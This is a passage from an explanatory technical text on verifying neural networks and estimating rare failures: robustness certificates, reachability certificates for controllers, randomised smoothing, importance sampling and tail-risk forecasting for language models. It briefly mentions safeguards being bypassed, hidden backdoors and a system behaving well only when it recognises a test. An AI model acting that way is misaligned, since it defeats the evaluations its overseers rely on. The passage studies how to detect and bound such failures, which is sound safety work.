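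The property can also be wrong. Suppose that the two-neuron network with c = 1.5 correctly classifies every point, as A where m(x) is positive and as B elsewhere. At (0.7, 0), m is 0.1, so the class is A. A box of radius 0.1 around this point also contains (0.8, 0), where m is −0.1 and the class is B. A verifier would report a violation for this network but pass one that output A throughout the box, even though that network would be wrong on a quarter of it. The correct class can also change within such a box around a real image, as it did for some of the attacked images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

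A network can be locally robust and still wrong. If it labels every image in the region an ostrich, it is locally robust whatever the images show, so certified accuracy also requires the correct label.

### Certificates for a controller's whole state space

Perception lacks a definition of failure, but for a controller, physics can supply one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe a machine by its state x, a short list of numbers such as positions and speeds. A state is acceptable if h(x) ≤ 0, where h might be a required clearance minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. The controller has to keep the state acceptable at every future step as well as the present one. For example, a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at ten metres per second has not hit it yet, but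 soon will.

Yang and colleagues therefore train a second network, V, as a safety certificate. It marks a state as safe when V(x) ≤ 0. If f(x) is the state one step later under the controller, V has to satisfy two conditions for every x in the state space:

V(x) ≤ 0 implies h(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ 0 implies V(f(x)) ≤ 0

Every marked state is then acceptable and leads to another marked state, so a system that starts in a marked state stays in acceptable states forever. This reduces a requirement about infinitely many steps to a property of a single step, which a verifier can check.

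To obtain such a certificate, Yang and colleagues used gradients to search for counterexamples, retrained V on them, and called a mixed-integer solver once the search found no more. They succeeded on nine tasks with two to six state variables, and the final proofs took between half a second and about five minutes. For a robot arm, the solver failed to prove the conditions 14 times before it succeeded, which shows that the gradient search had missed many violations. An earlier, unverified certificate for a robot dog had marked a state as safe, but the robot broke the safety constraint from that state.

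However, both conditions hold trivially if V is positive everywhere, because no state is then marked as safe. In some experiments, training on counterexamples shrank the safe region until it disappeared. Yang and colleagues added a term to the loss to counter this. They estimated that the share of truly safe states marked by the final certificates ranged from 96.2% for a pendulum to 40.3% for the robot arm. The verification benchmark cersyve, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, is based on these tasks.

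### Image changes from a generative model

A box of pixel changes is a poor description of many ordinary changes to an image. Slanting a handwritten digit can move the edge of a stroke by a pixel, which turns a black pixel white. A box that allowed every pixel to change that much would contain every possible image.

The dist_shift benchmark describes slanting with a generative model. Ladner and colleagues explain that this network takes an original digit and a few numbers describing the change, and outputs the slanted digit. The designers connected it to an MNIST classifier to form one network. The original image stays fixed, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for all values of the other numbers within a small region. Of the combined network's 792 inputs, 784 are the fixed pixels and only eight vary.

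Another benchmark in the competition applies the idea to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its generative model produces the camera view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. A property can then refer to the aircraft's position instead of pixels.

These proofs cover only images that the generative model can produce. If the model cannot generate fog, a proof about the taxiing controller does not apply in fog. The model may also distort a digit so badly that the original label no longer fits. The property then requires a wrong answer, as local robustness sometimes does.

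### Boxes of sentence embeddings

Each box in the safeNLP benchmark encloses the embeddings (lists of numbers) of several versions of a sentence, but most points in the box do not correspond to any sentence. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap and measure how much it matters.

They generated new variants of the sentences in two data sets, one of questions about whether a chatbot is human and one of medical queries, and counted how many fell inside the regions they were trying to verify. Each region was either a cube of fixed radius around an original sentence or a box fitted around altered versions of it. The table gives the share of regions that the verifier ERAN proved and the share of new variants that lay in any region, proved or not.

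| Regions | Human-or-chatbot: proved | Human-or-chatbot: variants inside | Medical: proved | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Fitted boxes | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

With the smallest cubes, 97.86% of the medical regions were verified, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. Someone who saw only the percentage would badly overestimate what had been achieved. Increasing the radius tenfold captures far more sentences but multiplies the volume of each cube by 10³⁰, and most of the proofs fail.

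Fitted boxes do better because they extend only in directions in which the altered sentences vary. The comparison is slightly biased in their favour, since Casadio and colleagues made the new variants with some of the same kinds of alteration they had used to build the boxes. Training the classifier against attacks inside the boxes, and replacing ERAN with the complete verifier Marabou, raised the share of verified fitted boxes to 45.12% for the chatbot questions and 82.24% for the medical queries.

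A box may also contain sentences that do not belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". One of its versions was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this sentence lies in the box, a proof about the box guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it.

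### The dispute over guarantees for general AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety guarantees for whole AI systems from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not. The cersyve certificates have the same structure on a small scale, with f as the world model, h as the specification and the mixed-integer solver as the verifier.

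The argument for this approach rests largely on the weakness of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT was tested for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers may also miss a deliberately hidden backdoor, or a system may behave well only because it recognises the test. For comparison, the paper reports that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

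Critics such as Dickson (2024) doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Suppose, for example, that a machine's state is a single number x that must stay between −1 and 1, and the world model predicts that the next state is 0.9x. Every allowed state then leads to another allowed state, so the machine is provably safe. If the real next state can differ from the prediction by up to e, the proof still works when e is at most 0.1, because 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. With e = 0.2, the proof fails because the state 1 can lead to 1.1.

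Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this by asking that the world model overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. The disagreement is then over whether anyone can justify a value for e, which takes measurement as well as mathematics. Engineers can measure how a robot arm moves, but even there, Yang and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between real robots and the networks they fitted to data in place of nonlinear equations of motion. No accepted equation describes how a chatbot's medical advice affects a reader's health. The specification is also a problem, since Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally.

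The critics' objection is strongest for systems that deal with people because, unlike bridges, these systems can face opponents who look for gaps in the engineer's model. But testing also rests on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. An explicit world model at least lets other people inspect and challenge its assumptions.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made progress on the proofs but has not settled this disagreement. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop in which one program trains a certificate on samples and another looks for counterexamples, much as in cersyve. The loop has worked on many control problems, but the second program needs full knowledge of the system's model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier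 can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error of a simplified model. These measurements could supply the value of e, provided they still held in conditions the agent had not encountered.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to use, because errors can enter at many other stages, from observation to planning, and persist through later updates.

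### Proving average accuracy

Another option is to prove a weaker property than the absence of failures. Mangal and colleagues argue that properties of a network's overall behaviour should be probabilistic, because a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs may be acceptable. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on a model's average accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs.

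"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has an exact specification and only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so running a model on all of them is a valid proof of its accuracy. The paper looks for shorter proofs by examining how the trained models work. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy the number with the most attention. One proof uses this structure to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst about their order. The paper averages its results over 151 models trained from different random seeds.

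| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| Use more of the model's structure | 70.2% | 2.1 × 10⁶ |

The second proof requires about four million times less computation than the first, but its bound is looser. It allows errors on up to 787,000 sequences, when the models actually make about 13,000, and it doesn't identify which sequences those are. The same proof strategies worked for all 151 models because they had all learned the same method, which is not guaranteed on harder tasks.

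These proofs also measure how well researchers understand a model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using them to grade explanations of a network's inner workings, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof. But the proof must treat every part of the network that the explanation leaves out as noise, and assume that this noise does as much damage as possible. In one family of proofs, a cruder bound on the noise cut the guaranteed accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues found that worst-case noise can grow quickly from one component to the next, even when the actual noise is small, and they consider this a key obstacle to such proofs.

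## Statistical guarantees from sampling

When a network is too large to verify, we can run it on random inputs and count the failures. If the network passes every test, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it fails. The calculation uses only the test results, so it works for a network of any size, but it doesn't show that the network never fails.

### What a clean run of tests proves

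Suppose a network fails with probability p on an input drawn from some distribution. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for p gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

If a network's true failure rate were higher than about ln(1/δ)/n, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent random tests would be below δ. So if we see none, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is no higher than this limit. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is about 3/n.

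To show with 95% confidence that a network fails at most once in a million inputs, we need about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, we need about 4.7 million in total. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. To show with the same confidence that its cars crash at most once per 100 million miles, the carmaker would need about 300 million test miles without a crash.

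The tests must be independent, and the network must not change in response to them. If developers fix the failures that a test set reveals and then run the same tests again, passing every test no longer supports the bound.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. With c = 1.999, the two-neuron network fails on just 0.025% of the square, in a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1. A thousand random tests have a 78% chance of all missing this strip, in which case we could correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. But PGD, the gradient search described earlier, finds a failure from three-quarters of its starting points.

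The input distribution can matter even when nobody is attacking the network. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about one in a million. They then had another model reword the question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For the worst rewording the estimate was 19%, which a million tests of the original wording would not have revealed.

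Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee for a score. Suppose we measure the margin on 999 random inputs and then draw one more from the same distribution. Each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the new margin is below all the others with probability at most 1/1,000. This probability averages over the choice of the first 999 inputs as well as the new one. Ladner and colleagues report that the verification tools NNV and n2v both include conformal methods. NNV's developers say its conformal method handles large networks and inputs better than its exact methods, but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

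### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can defeat all these guarantees by choosing inputs that the test distribution rarely produces. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because the defender supplies the randomness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use it to turn any classifier into a new one whose answers come with a proved radius. The new classifier works as follows:

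1. Make many copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p is above ½, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

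To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance. We know only that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a share p of the old cloud, so we have to allow for the classifier that gives it least often on the new one. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. The old centre is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary, and the move brings it d/σ closer. The winning answer therefore keeps a probability of at least

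Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which is above ½ whenever d is less than R. If p is all we know, no larger radius is possible.

The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so non-convexity in the input cannot invalidate it. It also doesn't require searching for the worst input or relaxing the network's neurons. A network whose answers change erratically under noise has a lower p and therefore a smaller radius.

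We can calculate p exactly for the two-neuron example if we extend its formula beyond the square. With c = 1.5 and σ = 0.5, the margin is positive on 92.1% of noisy copies of (0, 0), which gives a certified radius of 0.70. The nearest failure of the original network is 0.75 away, but the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which is a different function.

For a deep network, p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower confidence limit on p. If the limit is not above ½, the method declines to answer. They cap the probability of a false certificate at 0.001 per image.

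The number of copies also limits the radius we can certify. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if the classifier gives that answer everywhere. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

### What smoothing costs

The table shows results for ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius. The last column gives the largest change an attacker could make to all 150,528 input values at once without exceeding the radius.

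| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Change to every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The original classifier also has to learn from noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't prepare it for them. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Predictions without a certificate need fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the method gave no answer for 12% of images. An attacker can raise that share, even within the certified radius, by choosing changes that leave the vote nearly even.

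The main weakness, shown in the last column, is that a Euclidean radius allows very little change per pixel when the image has many inputs. Changing each of n inputs by ε moves the image a distance of ε√n, so covering the change of 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet would require a radius of about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. If we double an image's height and width by repeating each pixel, averaging each block of four noisy pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can both double. But ε√n doubles too, so the guaranteed change per pixel stays the same.

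These results date from 2019. According to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), later work obtained larger radii by adding adversarial training, and other noise distributions can certify regions of other shapes. The survey also lists several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

### Testing where failures are likely

Random tests waste most of their effort on easy inputs. Importance sampling chooses difficult inputs more often, then corrects for having done so by weighting each result by

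(probability of the input in normal use) / (probability of the input in the test)

Suppose a dangerous kind of situation arises once in a million runs, and we make it half of our tests. Each failure in those tests gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. If 50 of 1,000 tests fail, all in that kind of situation, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in ten million. The other 500 tests each have a weight of about 2, so one failure among them would raise the estimate to about 0.002. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far too low if the tests miss an important kind of failure.

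To find the dangerous situations, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether an agent would fail from a given starting situation. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learned from earlier versions of the same agents, which failed more often. One agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and another kept a simulated human body standing.

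To find a failure, they drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting situations, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they sampled situations with probability proportional to the square root of the predicted risk and weighted the results. The table gives the median number of runs, over five agents, needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

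| Task | Find a failure: random | Find a failure: guided | Estimate the rate: random | Estimate the rate: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Random testing of the standing agent would have needed more runs than training did to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of this agent. In random tests, 36 of them never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36. Guided testing led to the choice of a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

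The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate it as low-risk, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it turns up several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help if the new failure is too rare for random tests to find.

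### Very low probabilities in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods against measured probabilities. Each method estimated how often a transformer with one, two or four layers would make a given token its top prediction on each of eight kinds of random text. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

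Two importance-sampling methods used gradients to choose input tokens that made the target token more likely. Another method used ordinary inputs instead. It recorded the model's final activations on these inputs and split each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It combined every first part with every second part, which gave about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counted how many produced the target token.

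Importance sampling was more accurate, but it fails if the search can't find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input with a given output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Recombining activations doesn't require such an input, but it assumes that the two parts are independent, which doesn't follow from their being uncorrelated.

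In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero, while recombining activations gave estimates that were too high. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which would be impossible in real use.

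Parulekar and Liu's method splits one rare event into a series of more likely ones. It samples activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with varied copies of those it kept, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. The method was less biased than recombining activations, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were also far too low, especially on hexadecimal text, because the fitted distribution didn't match the extremes of the real activations. Underestimates may be worse than overestimates in a safety test.

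These experiments cover only single tokens, and the input tokens were chosen independently, unlike those in real text. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model's whole answer to a query is harmful. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

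Such probabilities matter because testing one answer per query can miss harmful answers that a model gives only some of the time. When Llama-3.1-8B always output the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

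Jones and colleagues forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test. They measure each test query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so we would expect 10⁻⁴ among 10,000 queries and about 0.002 among 100,000.

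This pattern comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and the constant factor corresponds to the Gumbel type.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries to several Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

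Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace this measure. Estimates made from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%, but this tests extrapolation only to a set 2.3 times as large.

The forecast assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten highest values continues far beyond the test. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) warns that such extrapolations are extremely difficult to evaluate in practice. Jones and colleagues could check their extrapolations only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. *Training Agents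 to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make the second assumption more accurate by training agents so that their highest risks are easier to forecast.

A rare type of query could break the pattern even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that almost always works. A test of 900 queries has less than a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest values would usually not reflect the trick. But 90,000 queries in deployment have an 83% chance of including at least one that uses it.
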